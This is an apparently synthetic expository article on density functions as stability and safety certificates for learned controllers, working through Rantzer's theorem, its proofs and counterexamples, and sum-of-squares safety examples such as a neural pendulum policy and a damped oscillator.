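# Density functions as certificates for learned controllers and agents

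## What is a certificate for a learned controller?

In control theory, a certificate is a function of a system's state that is used to prove something about the system's future behavior without computing that behavior. If the function satisfies certain inequalities at every state, a theorem guarantees that the system ends up at a target, or that it never enters a dangerous region. The oldest kind is the Lyapunov function, named after Aleksandr Lyapunov, a Russian mathematician who studied the stability of motion in the late 19th century. Anders Rantzer introduced the density function as a counterpart to Lyapunov's in *A dual to Lyapunov's stability theorem* (2001). Chaudhary, Murti and Bhattacharyya trained density functions as neural networks, together with the controllers they are meant to certify, in *Blending Neural Control Density Functions for Stabilization and Safety* (2026).

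### A pendulum and its controller

Consider a pendulum with a motor at its pivot. Its state x is a pair of numbers, the angle θ measured from the hanging position and the angular velocity ω. Gravity, friction and the motor's torque τ fix how fast each number changes. In units that make the constants equal to one,

θ̇ = ω,  ω̇ = −sin θ − ω + τ,

where a dot stands for a rate of change. A rule that assigns a rate of change to every state is a vector field. One can picture it as an arrow at each point of the (θ, ω) plane, showing where the state goes next, and a trajectory is a path that follows the arrows.

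A policy, written π, chooses the torque from the state. *Policy Search on the Driven Inverted Pendulum*, a worked example from the open-source scientific computing project SciML, uses a neural network with two hidden layers of twenty units each as the policy. The pendulum and network together form the closed-loop system ẋ = F(x), whose rate of change depends only on the state. Here F(x) = f(x) + g(x)π(x), where f describes the motion without control and g describes how the control enters. For the pendulum, f is (ω, −sin θ − ω) and g is (0, 1). A certificate applies to F, so retraining the network changes F and requires a new proof.

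SciML's network is supposed to swing the pendulum up to θ = π and hold it there. In two simulations, one starting from hanging at rest and one from a random state, the pendulum ended about 0.0013 radians from the vertical with almost no velocity. That may be good enough for engineering, but it is weak evidence for a claim about all initial states. Even a million runs would leave infinitely many untested states between any two tested ones. Trajectories that start close together stay close for a while, but near a balancing point they can separate quickly and end up in different places.

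The same figures include a small offset that a plot can hide. When the pendulum is exactly upright and still, the network applies a torque of about −0.001, so upright is not a rest state of the closed-loop system. Both runs stopped at the same position, tilted less than a tenth of a degree from vertical. A theorem that this controller converges to the exact vertical would therefore be false.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

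Certificates replace a claim about infinitely many trajectories with an inequality at each state. A Lyapunov function V works like an energy. It is zero at the target x*, positive everywhere else, and satisfies

∇V(x)·F(x) < 0 for every x other than x*.

The gradient ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest, so its dot product with the arrow F(x) is the rate at which V changes along the trajectory through x. If the target is a rest state and the inequality holds on a suitable region that trajectories cannot leave, then trajectories that start close to the target stay close, and every trajectory in the region converges to it (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022, in the survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*). The region therefore lies inside the target's region of attraction, the set of all initial states whose trajectories converge to the target.

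Safety needs a different function. Given a set of initial states and a set of unsafe ones, a barrier certificate B is at most zero on the first and positive on the second, and it satisfies

∇B(x)·F(x) ≤ −γB(x) for every x,

with γ some positive constant. Where B is zero the right-hand side vanishes, so B cannot rise there and no trajectory can cross to the positive side. This proves avoidance and nothing about arrival. A pendulum that hangs still for ever, far from anything unsafe, is perfectly safe.

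### A candidate and a separate check

Neither condition gives a method for finding the function. According to Dawson and colleagues, engineers designed certificates by hand before good numerical methods existed, relying heavily on intuition and luck. A neural certificate is a neural network found by training. The program samples states, measures any violation of the inequalities there, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. It can adjust the policy at the same time to make the controller easier to certify. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) is an early example of learning both together.

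Training produces a candidate certificate. SciML built V so that it is never negative and trained the decrease condition on 5,000 sampled states. When checked on a grid of roughly the same number of states, the rate of change of V ranged from −240.7 to +0.049. A single positive value breaks the proof. Even if every value had been negative, the states between grid points would have remained unchecked, which is why Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM2Cert* that passing a check on samples "provides no guarantee".

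The proof has to come from a separate step that uses full knowledge of F and covers the whole region. The verifier in Li, Zhong and colleagues' tutorial, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". If it finds a state that violates an inequality, the learner can add that state to its training set and retrain. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) calls this loop the learner-verifier framework. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, uses "neural proofs" to mean proof rules combined with networks trained and checked in this way.

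The division of labour matters because the proof does not depend on where the candidate came from. Cao and colleagues take theirs from a language model. In one of their examples, the initial states fill a disc of radius 0.6 around the origin, the unsafe states fill a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2), and the model's barrier is the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The circle encloses every initial state and no unsafe ones. Automatic provers then showed that the controller respects its limits and that all arrows on the circle point inwards. Nobody needs to trust the language model, because a wrong guess would only have wasted some computing time.

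### Divergence, volume and "almost every"

Lyapunov and barrier conditions follow one trajectory at a time. Density functions deal in volumes of initial states, and for that one more piece of calculus is necessary. Picture thousands of identical pendulums, all released from slightly different states, as a patch of dots in the (θ, ω) plane. As each dot follows its arrow the patch drifts, stretches and changes its area. The divergence of F,

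∇·F = ∂F₁/∂x₁ + … + ∂Fₙ/∂xₙ,

is the relative rate at which a tiny patch gains volume. It is positive where the arrows spread apart and negative where they crowd together. For the pendulum with its motor off the calculation takes one line. The first component, ω, does not depend on θ and contributes nothing, while friction contributes −1 through the second. Every patch therefore shrinks at the same relative rate, to about 37% of its area after one unit of time. With the network in the loop the divergence is −1 + ∂π/∂ω, which varies from place to place.

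A shrinking patch need not be on its way to the target, since it can also thin out into a long filament that goes somewhere else. Nor does a set need to be empty to have no volume. A curve in the plane has no area and a surface in space has no volume, and "almost every initial state" means all of them apart from such a set. Rantzer gives a system in the plane,

ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₁² − x₂²,  ẋ₂ = −2x₂ + 2x₁x₂,

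with rest states at the origin and at (2, 0). A trajectory that starts on the horizontal axis at x₁ = 2 or beyond never reaches the origin. Every other trajectory tends to it, including those that start a hair's breadth above or below that half-line.

For the pendulum, such exceptions are unavoidable. When the pendulum is momentarily still, its acceleration is −sin θ + π(θ, 0), which varies continuously with the angle and returns to its starting value after a full turn. A controller that holds the pendulum up pushes it back from both sides, so the acceleration changes sign at the top. It must change sign again somewhere else on the circle, and a pendulum released at rest at that angle stays there. No Lyapunov function can strictly decrease at such a state, because the state does not change. *On topological obstructions to global stabilization of an inverted pendulum* (2017) recounts the general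 result, and Vasconcelos, Rantzer and colleagues (2008), in *Rotational motion with almost global stability*, meet the same obstacle when they estimate the orientation of a rigid body. The most a continuous policy can achieve in these systems is convergence from almost every state.

The claim is weaker than it may sound, though, because "almost every" refers to volume, regardless of where a machine usually starts. If a policy applies no torque to a pendulum hanging straight down at rest, that state is an exception, and it is also the state a real pendulum is most likely to be in when someone switches on the motor.

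### The substance picture

Rantzer gives the density function ρ a physical reading. Suppose that every point of the state space is a source of some substance, and that the arrows of F carry the substance along. Wait until the amount at each place outside the target has stopped changing, and let ρ(x) be the density at x. In any small region, what flows out minus what flows in must then equal what the sources inside produce. The divergence of the product ρF measures exactly this net outflow per unit of volume, so the divergence condition

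∇·(ρF) > 0

means that production is positive everywhere outside the target (strictly, almost everywhere).

A simple example is the line segment from 0 to 1, with the target at 0 and F(x) = −x, so that everything drifts towards the target at a speed equal to its distance from it. Each unit of length produces one unit of substance per unit of time. Everything produced between x and 1 must pass x, so the flow there is 1 − x. Dividing by the speed, x, gives the density ρ(x) = (1 − x)/x. The density is 1 at x = 0.5, 99 at x = 0.01, and infinite at the target. The product ρF is −(1 − x), and its derivative is 1, which is the production rate.

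The density ρ is informative because the substance accumulates only at the target. If trajectories from a set of initial states with positive volume kept circling somewhere else, the sources in that set would feed that place forever, and the density could not settle at a finite value. Some trajectories may still never reach the target, but their initial states must form a set of zero volume, which produces no substance. Rantzer's theorem turns this argument into a proof, with an extra condition to handle substance escaping to infinity.

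### Other things called density

The word has two other uses in the same literature, and both invite confusion. One is the probability density of an uncertain state. In *Neural ODE Control for Trajectory Approximation of Continuity Equation* (2022), for instance, the initial state is random and the flow carries its distribution forward in time. A single equation connects this with Rantzer's function:

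∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρF) = φ,

where φ is the supply, positive where new states appear and negative where states leave, as in *Optimal Safe Controller Synthesis* (2019). A probability density has no supply, integrates to one and changes over time. Rantzer's ρ has a positive supply and stands still. Nor does it need a finite total: on the line segment the amount of substance near the target is infinite. *The strong stability of the Perron-Frobenius semigroup and almost global attractivity* (2026), which constructs functions that satisfy Rantzer's inequality, requires a finite total only outside each ball around the target. A network that estimates where trajectories are likely to be, a learned state density, belongs with the probability densities. It makes a prediction, and no theorem turns that prediction into a guarantee by itself.

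The other use of "density" comes from machine learning, where a density model estimates how common a state is in the training data. That estimate alone does not predict where the closed-loop system will go. *Lyapunov Density Models* combines this kind of estimate, not Rantzer's density, with Lyapunov's idea to keep the system in states that resemble the controller's training data.

Someone who receives a density function for a controller like SciML's will want to know whether it proves convergence, avoidance of unsafe states or both, and with which exceptions. They will also want to know whether it was found by hand, by optimisation over polynomials or by training a network, and whether anyone has proved that it satisfies the divergence condition. That condition involves the density, the dynamics and the policy, along with their derivatives, and must hold at every point of a continuous region.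 Until someone proves that it does, a learned ρ is an unproven candidate, like SciML's V.

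## Why does a density function prove that almost every trajectory converges?

Rantzer places the target at the origin and writes |x| for the distance of a state x from it. His theorem makes four assumptions about the closed-loop system ẋ = F(x) and the function ρ:

- F is continuously differentiable and F(0) = 0, so the target is a rest state.
- ρ is non-negative, and continuously differentiable everywhere except possibly at the origin.
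- The integral of ρ(x)|F(x)|/|x| over all states with |x| ≥ 1 is finite.
- ∇·(ρF) > 0 at almost every state.

Then, for almost every initial state, the trajectory exists for all future time and converges to the origin. The conclusion has to include existence because a solution of a differential equation can go to infinity in finite time.

The first assumption excludes some learned controllers as they stand. With SciML's network, the target has to be the slightly tilted angle at which the pendulum actually comes to rest. A network of rectified linear units has kinks in its output, so the resulting F is not continuously differentiable.

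### Liouville's formula

Call the integral of ρ over a region Z the ρ-mass of Z, and write φₜ(x) for the state that the system reaches from x after time t. As time passes, the trajectories carry the whole region Z to a new region φₜ(Z). Liouville's formula gives the change in mass along the way:

mass of φₜ(Z) − mass of Z = ∫₀ᵗ ( ∫ ∇·(ρF) dx over φₛ(Z) ) ds.

The formula holds as long as the moving region stays where ρ is smooth and has a finite integral. Each tiny patch of the region has a mass equal to its density times its volume. Its volume changes at the relative rate ∇·F, and the density at its centre changes at the rate ∇ρ·F. By the product rule, its mass changes at the rate ∇ρ·F + ρ∇·F = ∇·(ρF) per unit of volume. Integrating this rate over the moving region and over time gives the formula.

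We can check this on the line segment with F(x) = −x and ρ(x) = (1 − x)/x. The interval from 0.5 to 1 has mass ln 2 − 0.5, or about 0.19. After time t, the flow has moved it to the interval from 0.5e⁻ᵗ to e⁻ᵗ, which has mass ln 2 − 0.5e⁻ᵗ. As t grows, the interval's length approaches zero while its mass rises towards ln 2, or about 0.69. The mass gained by time t, 0.5(1 − e⁻ᵗ), equals the production rate of 1 times the interval's length, integrated over time.

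If the divergence condition holds, every region of positive volume gains mass as the flow moves it. A region that the flow carries onto itself cannot gain mass, so it must have zero volume. The proof shows that the states that fail to converge form such a region.

### The proof when the target is stable

Fix a radius r, and let Z be the set of initial states whose trajectories are farther than r from the origin at arbitrarily late times. If Z has zero volume for r = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the theorem follows, because the union of countably many sets of zero volume has zero volume.

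Suppose for the moment that the speed |F(x)| is at most C|x| for some constant C, which prevents any trajectory from escaping in finite time, and that ρ has a finite integral outside every ball around the origin. Suppose also that the origin is stable, meaning that trajectories stay within any given distance of it if they start close enough. Moving along a trajectory does not change whether it keeps going back outside the ball, so φₜ(Z) = Z. By stability, trajectories that start close enough to the origin never reach distance r, so Z lies outside some smaller ball around the origin. The integral of ρ over Z is therefore finite, and the left-hand side of Liouville's formula is zero because it subtracts this integral from itself. The right-hand side integrates an almost everywhere positive function over Z and over a time t, so it can only be zero if Z has zero volume.

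The sign of ρ played no part in this. Rantzer accordingly allows ρ to take negative values when the origin is stable.

### The proof without stability

If the origin is not stable, Z may extend to the origin, where ρ can have infinite mass, and the difference between two infinite masses need not be zero. Rantzer avoids this problem by looking at the system once per unit of time and keeping only the states with |x| ≥ r, whose total mass is finite. Let T = φ₁ be the map that advances the system by one time unit, and redefine Z as the set of states with |x| ≥ r that return to this region infinitely often under T. Let T⁻¹(Z) be the set of states that T maps into Z, and let μ denote mass.

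Since regions gain mass as they move, μ(T⁻¹(Y)) ≤ μ(Y) for every region Y, and in particular for Z. The work lies in the opposite inequality. Every state in Z comes back to Z sooner or later, so one can sort Z by the time of first return: R₁ comes back after one step, R₂ after two, and so on. The set T⁻¹(Z) consists of R₁ and some states outside Z, say E₁. The states that lead into E₁ one step earlier have at most the mass of E₁. Those of them that lie in Z are precisely R₂. Call the others E₂ and repeat:

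μ(T⁻¹(Z)) = μ(R₁) + μ(E₁) ≥ μ(R₁) + μ(R₂) + μ(E₂) ≥ … ≥ μ(R₁) + μ(R₂) + μ(R₃) + … = μ(Z).

So the two masses are equal and finite. Rantzer proves this by induction, as a theorem about abstract measures, and relates it to Poincaré's recurrence theorem.

We can now apply Liouville's formula to T⁻¹(Z) as it flows into Z, because the speed bound keeps the moving set at least re⁻ᶜ from the origin, in the region where ρ is smooth. The set gains no mass during this unit of time. Since the divergence is positive at almost every state, a set with positive volume would gain mass, so T⁻¹(Z) has zero volume, and so does Z. Almost every trajectory therefore eventually stays within r of the origin at whole-number times. Between those times, its distance from the origin can grow by a factor of at most eᶜ. Since r was arbitrary, almost every trajectory converges to the origin.

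To remove the two convenience assumptions, that |F|/|x| is bounded and ρ is integrable, Rantzer multiplies ρ by a positive function and divides F by the same function. This leaves ρF and its divergence unchanged, and the new system follows the same paths at a different speed. The multiplier is roughly |F|/|x| where that ratio is large, so the new speed is at most |x| and the new density is about ρ|F|/|x|, the quantity in the third assumption.

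### A density measures time

For systems in which F is globally Lipschitz (it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two states), van Handel, in *Almost Global Stochastic Stability*, gives a different proof. He considers the states that will be farther than ε from the origin at time t. Their mass can never become negative, and it falls at a rate equal to the production inside the set. The total production over all times is therefore at most the mass that was there at the beginning. Exchanging the order of integration turns this bound into

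∫ ∇·(ρF)(x) · (time spent farther than ε, starting from x) dx ≤ ρ-mass of the region |x| > ε.

The right-hand side is finite, so almost every trajectory spends only a finite total time outside the ball. Each trip from distance ε to 2ε takes at least (ln 2)/C, so the trajectory makes only finitely many such trips and eventually stays within 2ε.

On the line segment, the two sides are equal. For ε = 0.01, both equal ln 100 − 0.99, so trajectories that start evenly spread over the segment take about 3.6 time units on average to get within 0.01 of the target. *Duality between cost and density in optimal control* (Rantzer and Hedlund, 2003) proves a corresponding identity on bounded regions, with elapsed time replaced by any running cost that vanishes at the target. But the theorem alone does not bound the time an individual trajectory takes, and some can take extremely long.

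### An example with a second rest state

Rantzer's planar system from the previous section,

F = (−2x₁ + x₁² − x₂², −2x₂ + 2x₁x₂),

shows the theorem at work where a Lyapunov function for the whole plane is impossible, because (2, 0) is also a rest state. Try ρ = |x|⁻ᵃ with a power a still to be chosen. Two short calculations give ∇·F = 4x₁ − 4 and x·F = (x₁ − 2)|x|². The gradient of ρ is −a|x|⁻ᵃ⁻²x, so

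∇·(ρF) = |x|⁻ᵃ[−a(x₁ − 2) + 4x₁ − 4] = |x|⁻ᵃ[(4 − a)x₁ + 2a − 4].

For any a other than 4, the term in x₁ makes the bracket negative somewhere. With a = 4, that term disappears and the divergence is 4|x|⁻⁴, which is positive everywhere away from the origin.

For the integrability condition it helps to write the state as a complex number z = x₁ + ix₂, which turns F into z(z − 2). Then |F|/|x| = |z − 2| ≤ |x| + 2, and in polar coordinates the integral of ρ|F|/|x| outside the unit disc is at most

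∫₁^∞ (s + 2)s⁻⁴ · 2πs ds = 4π.

All four assumptions hold, so almost every trajectory tends to the origin.

This system is simple enough to solve, which allows a direct check. Along a trajectory the ratio (z − 2)/z is multiplied by e²ᵗ, and therefore

z(t) = 2/(1 − ce²ᵗ), where c = 1 − 2/z(0).

The denominator normally grows without bound, so z tends to zero. If c = 0, the system starts at (2, 0) and stays there. If c is a real number between 0 and 1, the system starts on the axis beyond 2, the denominator reaches zero, and the trajectory escapes to infinity. From (3, 0) this takes ½ ln 3, or about 0.55 time units. A trajectory from (3, 0.01) converges, but first travels about 300 units away from the origin. An engineer would hardly count that as success, but the theorem does not distinguish it from a direct approach.

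At the second rest state, (2, 0), the density ρ is 1/16. F is zero there, so the production ∇·(ρF) reduces to ρ∇·F. Since ∇·F = 4, the production is 1/4. Substance does not pile up at this point because the flow around it spreads apart and carries the substance away.

The theorem still applies if the divergence is zero on a set of zero volume. For example, if the coefficient −2 in the second component becomes −6, the system has four rest states, and ρ = |x|⁻⁴ gives a divergence of 16x₂²|x|⁻⁶, which is zero on the whole horizontal axis. *Local Implications of Almost Global Stability*, by Monzón and Potrie, gives a three-dimensional example in which the trajectories in an entire plane circle the origin forever, while ρ = |x|⁻⁸ proves that almost all other trajectories converge.

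### Why each assumption matters

Rantzer's first example is the system F(x) = x on the line, with ρ = −x⁻⁴. Here ρF = −x⁻³ has the positive derivative 3x⁻⁴, and the integral condition also holds, but every trajectory except the one at rest goes to infinity. Neither version of the theorem covers this case, because ρ is negative and the origin is unstable. No non-negative ρ can satisfy both conditions for this system. For example, ρ = 1 gives a positive divergence but an infinite integral. In general, ρ(x)x has to increase from a non-negative value on the positive half-line, so beyond x = 1 it stays above some positive constant c. Then ρ ≥ c/x there, so the integral is infinite.

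His second example is F(x) = (x² − 1)x with ρ = x⁻². The product ρF is x − 1/x, and its derivative 1 + x⁻² is positive. Trajectories that start between −1 and 1 converge to the origin, and those that start outside escape in finite time. By the explicit solution that Lorenzetti and Weiss give in *The strong stability of the Perron-Frobenius semigroup and almost global attractivity*, the trajectory from x = 2 escapes after ½ ln(4/3), or about 0.14 time units. The theorem's conclusion fails even though the density itself has a finite integral over |x| ≥ 1. The theorem's integrability condition isn't met, because ρ|F|/|x| tends to 1 at large distances and so has an infinite integral. The substance moves so fast there that its density stays low even as an ever larger amount flows away to infinity, and the factor |F|/|x| in the integral accounts for this speed.

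The inequality ∇·(ρF) > 0 must also be strict. For the rotation F = (x₂, −x₁), the function ρ = |x|⁻⁴ satisfies every other condition, but ∇·(ρF) is zero and the trajectories circle the origin instead of converging to it.

The density ρ is allowed to be infinite at the origin because a finite total mass can lead to a contradiction. Since F is smooth, no trajectory starting elsewhere reaches the origin in finite time. If trajectories also exist for all past and future times, the flow maps the set of all states other than the origin onto itself. If the total mass were finite, the mass of this set could not change, but by Liouville's formula it would have to grow. A neural network with bounded output cannot represent such a ρ directly, so it has to model ρ as a quotient or leave out a neighbourhood of the target.

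### Does every convergent system have a density?

Rantzer proved the converse in *A converse theorem for density functions* (2002). The theorem's conditions, as stated in the lecture slides *Density functions and sum-of-squares methods* (2017) from Lund's engineering faculty, LTH, require that F is twice continuously differentiable, |F|/|x| is bounded, and the origin is stable. Under these conditions, almost every trajectory tends to the origin if and only if there is a non-negative ρ, integrable outside a neighbourhood of the origin, with ∇·(ρF) > 0 almost everywhere.

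The substance picture suggests how to build one. Choose a positive production rate ψ. The density at x is then everything released upstream that is now passing through x:

ρ(x) = ∫₀^∞ ψ(φ₋ₜ(x)) Jₜ(x) dt,

where Jₜ(x) is the volume that a tiny patch around x had a time t ago, relative to its volume now. On the line segment with ψ = 1, a patch at x was eᵗ times as long a time t ago, and it entered at the right-hand end ln(1/x) time units ago. The integral gives 1/x − 1, the density found earlier.

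Rajaram, Vaidya and Fardad, in *Connection between almost everywhere stability of an ODE and advection PDE*, use this formula to prove an equivalence for invariant sets in a compact state space. They replace the assumption of local stability with a stronger kind of convergence, in which the volume of initial states still outside a neighbourhood of the target at time t has a finite integral over time. They also followed trajectories backwards to compute densities numerically for a damped pendulum and for the Van der Pol oscillator, whose trajectories settle into a loop. Following trajectories requires simulating the system, which a certificate is supposed to make unnecessary.

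How much does the stability condition exclude? Consider

ẋ₁ = x₁² − x₂², ẋ₂ = 2x₁x₂.

Its trajectories run along circles through the origin, leaving on the right and returning on the left. Only those that start on the positive x₁-axis fail to return, but the origin is unstable, because a start close to that axis first leads far away. Monzón and Potrie suspected that this system has no density, although they could only exclude powers of |x|. There is one, however:

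ρ = |x|⁻⁴ exp(−x₁/|x|²).

The divergence of |x|⁻⁴F is zero, and x₁/|x|² decreases at rate 1 along every trajectory, so ∇·(ρF) = ρ, which is positive. Outside the unit disc, ρ|F|/|x| is at most e|x|⁻³, which has a finite integral there.

Monzón and Potrie also state a theorem: if a density exists and the linearised system has an eigenvalue with negative real part (some direction in which it contracts exponentially), then the origin is locally stable. From this they conclude that the same system with a third coordinate, ẋ₃ = −x₃, converges from almost everywhere and yet has no density. Their proof treats 1/ρ as a Lyapunov function near the origin, which works only if ρ becomes infinite from every direction. The definition does not demand that. With r² = x₁² + x₂², take

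ρ = r⁻⁴ exp(−x₃² − (2x₁ + x₃²)/r²),

and ρ = 0 on the x₃-axis. This function is smooth away from the origin, the integral condition holds, and

∇·(ρF) = ρ[1 + 2x₃²(1 + (1 + x₁)/r²)].

The bracket is at least 1, since (1 + x₁)/r² never falls below −1/4. So the three-dimensional system has a density, and a density does not guarantee local stability even under the extra condition. Showing that trajectories stay close to the target requires a separate proof.

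Lorenzetti and Weiss avoid the stability assumption by working directly with transport. They treat an initial distribution over the state space as water that moves with the system, and remove any that enters a small neighbourhood of the target, chosen so that trajectories cannot leave it. If almost no trajectory escapes in finite time, then almost every trajectory converges exactly when the remaining water tends to zero for every such neighbourhood and every initial distribution with a finite total. They sketch how to sum the moving water over time to get a function that satisfies Rantzer's inequality, but leave open the rigorous argument and the step from the inequality back to their condition for general target sets.

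A density may be very hard to find even where one exists. LTH repeats a warning by the control theorist David Angeli about the damped pendulum with its motor off and the hanging position as the target. Since ∇·F = −1 everywhere, the divergence condition forces ρ to grow at least as fast as eᵗ along every trajectory where it isn't zero. Some exceptional trajectories approach the upright rest state, where ρ is finite, so ρ must be exactly zero along their whole length. A numerical method would have to place the zeros of ρ exactly on a curve unknown in advance, which the slides call "virtually impossible".

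### Sets as targets, finite time and noise

Many controllers aim for a set of states rather than a single point. In *On the Almost Global Stability of Invariant Sets*, Karabacak, Wisniewski and Leth (2016) replace the origin with any compact set A that trajectories cannot leave. They require ρ to satisfy the divergence condition, to be positive almost everywhere outside A, and to have a finite integral outside every neighbourhood of A. They also assume that all trajectories exist for all future time, which removes the need for the factor |F|/|x|. They first prove the result for systems that move in discrete steps, then apply it to the continuous system sampled at shorter and shorter intervals.

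The change makes a difference in practice. For their own example, with one sign corrected,

ẋ = −sign(x)|x|ᵃ(1 + e^(−|x|)) with a > 1,

the function ρ = |x|⁻ᵃ gives ∇·(ρF) = e^(−|x|), which is positive, and has a finite integral away from the origin, so their theorem proves convergence. Rantzer's integral is infinite here, because ρ|F|/|x| falls off only like 1/|x|. His condition fails for this ρ although the system converges from every initial state.

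Their main example has a closed loop as its target, made of two rest states and the two trajectories that connect them. With v = (2x² − x⁴ + 2y²)/4, the system is

ẋ = −y, ẏ = x − x³ − εy(v − ¼),

and the loop is the curve v = ¼. The density ρ = 1/(¼ − v) becomes infinite on the loop, and inside it ∇·(ρF) is exactly ε. For positive ε, almost every trajectory inside therefore approaches the loop, the exception being the rest state in the middle. Karabacak and colleagues point out that swing-up controllers for a pendulum on a cart steer towards a loop of this kind. Such a proof establishes that the pendulum gets arbitrarily near the loop, and a second controller still has to catch it at the top.

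If the density has a finite total, almost every trajectory reaches the target set in finite time, according to *Almost Global Finite-time Stability of Invariant Sets* (Karabacak, Wisniewski and Kivilcim, 2018). The total cannot be finite when F is smooth and the target is a single rest state. Changing the speed on the line segment to √x shows why a finite total implies arrival in finite time. Then F(x) = −√x, which is not smooth at the target, and a trajectory from x arrives after time 2√x. With production 1, the density is (1 − x)/√x, and its integral over the segment is 4/3, which is also the average arrival time.

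Van Handel extends the theorem to systems with random disturbances that vanish at the origin. His condition adds a second-derivative noise term to the divergence and implies that the system converges with probability one from almost every initial state.

If F also depends on time, ∂ρ/∂t is added to the divergence. Masubuchi and Kikuchi (2021) prove this version without assuming stability in *Lyapunov Density Criteria for Time-Varying and Periodically Time-Varying Nonlinear Systems*. They use an integral condition over states and times together, but for periodic systems an integral over the states is enough. In their example ẋ = −(1 + sin t)x³, the time-independent function ρ = x⁻⁴ works, and the total production is (1 + sin t)/x².

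The theorem also applies to a limited region, which suits a controller that isn't expected to work everywhere. The density ρ must be positive inside the region and fall to zero at its boundary. Along a trajectory, ρ multiplied by the relative volume of a small patch of states moving with it never decreases, so ρ cannot reach zero in finite time and the trajectory cannot leave the region. Conversely, if the origin is asymptotically stable and F and its derivatives satisfy mild bounds, such a density exists on the whole region of attraction.

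## How can a density function prove that unsafe states are avoided?

A density that is positive inside a region and falls to zero at its boundary keeps trajectories inside the region. Rantzer and Prajna (2004), in *On Analysis and Synthesis of Safe Control Laws*, turned this effect into a safety theorem. Take an open region X of the state space and, within it, an open set X₀ of initial states and an open set Xᵤ of unsafe ones. Suppose that a continuously differentiable function ρ satisfies

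- ρ > 0 at every initial state,
- ρ ≤ 0 at every unsafe state,
- ∇·(ρF) ≥ 0 throughout X.

Then no trajectory that starts in X₀ and stays in X reaches Xᵤ. The theorem needs no integral condition, and the production ∇·(ρF) may be zero. But ρ can now be negative, so it can be pictured as the density of a substance only where it is positive.

### Two proofs

Rantzer and Prajna prove safety by contradiction. Suppose a trajectory led from an initial state to an unsafe one in time T. Because both sets are open, a small ball of initial states around the first one would also end up inside Xᵤ. The ball would start with positive ρ-mass and finish with a mass of at most zero. But by Liouville's formula, the change in its mass equals the total production along the way, which is not negative. So no such trajectory exists.

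A second proof follows a single trajectory. The chain rule gives ∇ρ·F as the rate of change of ρ along it, and the product rule turns this into

dρ/dt = ∇·(ρF) − ρ∇·F.

Call this the growth identity, and let J(t) be the volume of a tiny patch moving with the state, relative to its volume at the start. As in the previous section, the product ρJ never decreases, so

ρ(x(t)) ≥ ρ(x(0))/J(t).

The patch keeps a positive volume for as long as the trajectory exists, so a density that starts positive stays positive, and the trajectory cannot enter a set where ρ ≤ 0. This argument does not need open sets. It proves safety for every trajectory that starts where ρ is positive, whereas the convergence theorem allows exceptions for a set of starting states with zero volume.

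### A worked example in the plane

Rantzer and Prajna test the theorem on

ẋ₁ = x₂,  ẋ₂ = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂.

This is a damped oscillator whose spring weakens as it stretches. It has a stable rest state at the origin and two saddles at (±√3, 0), which trajectories approach from some directions and leave in others. The initial states fill a disc of radius 0.5 around (1.5, 0), and the unsafe states fill a disc of radius 0.4 around (−1, −1).

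The theorem as stated does not apply to the whole plane. At a rest state the production is ρ∇·F, and here ∇·F = −1 everywhere, so the production is non-negative only if ρ ≤ 0. But the saddle at (√3, 0) lies inside the initial disc, where ρ has to be positive. Trajectories that settle at the origin are also a problem. As with the damped pendulum, a positive ρ has to grow at least as fast as eᵗ along them, and no polynomial can do that.

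Rantzer and Prajna therefore drop the divergence condition inside two discs, one of radius 0.5 around the origin and one of radius 0.4 around (1.5, 0), which contains the saddle. They instead require ρ to be at least 0.1 on the edges of both discs. Neither disc contains unsafe states, so a trajectory is safe while it stays inside one. If it leaves, ρ is positive where it exits, and the growth identity applies from there.

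They found a suitable ρ by sum-of-squares programming, a form of convex optimisation that proves a polynomial non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares. This ρ is a polynomial of degree eight with 23 terms, and it is about 0.87 at the centre of the initial disc and about −196 at the centre of the unsafe one. The same paper proves safety with a barrier certificate of degree four, which needs no excluded discs.

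### When the density is negative on the initial set

Rantzer and Prajna also propose a shortcut for systems with ∇·F ≤ 0, in which volumes never grow. In their Remark 3, they drop the sign conditions and ask only that ρ be larger at every initial state than at every unsafe state. For the oscillator this yields a much simpler function, with no excluded discs:

ρ = −1.617 + 1.001x₁ + 0.2512x₂ − 0.4257x₁² − 0.7985x₁x₂ − 0.5973x₂² + 0.4203x₁³x₂.

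Its value is −1.07 at the centre of the initial disc and −4.27 at the centre of the unsafe one, so the order is right but both values are negative. With ∇·F = −1 the growth identity reads

dρ/dt = ∇·(ρF) + ρ,

and a negative ρ can now fall even though the production is positive. At (1.5, 0) the production is 0.90, so ρ falls at a rate of about 0.18. The trajectory from that point converges to the origin, where ρ is −1.617. In general the identity guarantees only that ρ stays above its initial value times eᵗ. Starting from −1.07, that bound reaches −4.27 after about 1.4 time units, and from then on it no longer excludes the centre of the unsafe disc.

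The volume argument fails for the same reason. When a patch with negative density shrinks, its mass rises towards zero, so its mass can increase while its density falls. The remark is therefore false as stated, as a system on the line shows. Let F(x) = −x and ρ(x) = −1 + x/10. The production is 1 − x/5, which is positive for all x below 5, and ∇·F is −1. The density is −0.90 at x = 1 and −0.95 at x = 0.5. If the initial set is a small interval around 1 and the unsafe set is a small interval around 0.5, all the conditions of the remark hold, but the trajectory from 1 reaches 0.5 after ln 2 time units.

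The remark becomes correct if ρ must also be non-negative on the initial set. Both terms on the right of the growth identity are then non-negative, so ρ never decreases along a trajectory. The simpler polynomial still fails, and no other polynomial would work on the whole plane. Trajectories from a neighbourhood of (1.5, 0) all end at the origin, where ρ ≤ 0. If ρ starts non-negative and never decreases, it must be zero throughout that neighbourhood, and a polynomial that is zero on an open set is zero everywhere. The polynomial of degree eight and the barrier certificate each still prove that the oscillator is safe.

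### Reaching a target on the way

Usually one wants to prove arrival as well as safety. Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *Primal-dual tests for safety and reachability*, showed that densities can do this too. The version in their later paper, *Convex programs for temporal verification of nonlinear dynamical systems*, combines the two properties in what is now called a reach-avoid certificate. Let X be a bounded region and Xᵣ a target set inside it. The conditions are

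- ρ > 0 on the initial set,
- ρ ≤ 0 on the unsafe set and on the outer boundary of X, except where that boundary belongs to the target,
- ∇·(ρF) > 0 everywhere in X outside the target, including the edges.

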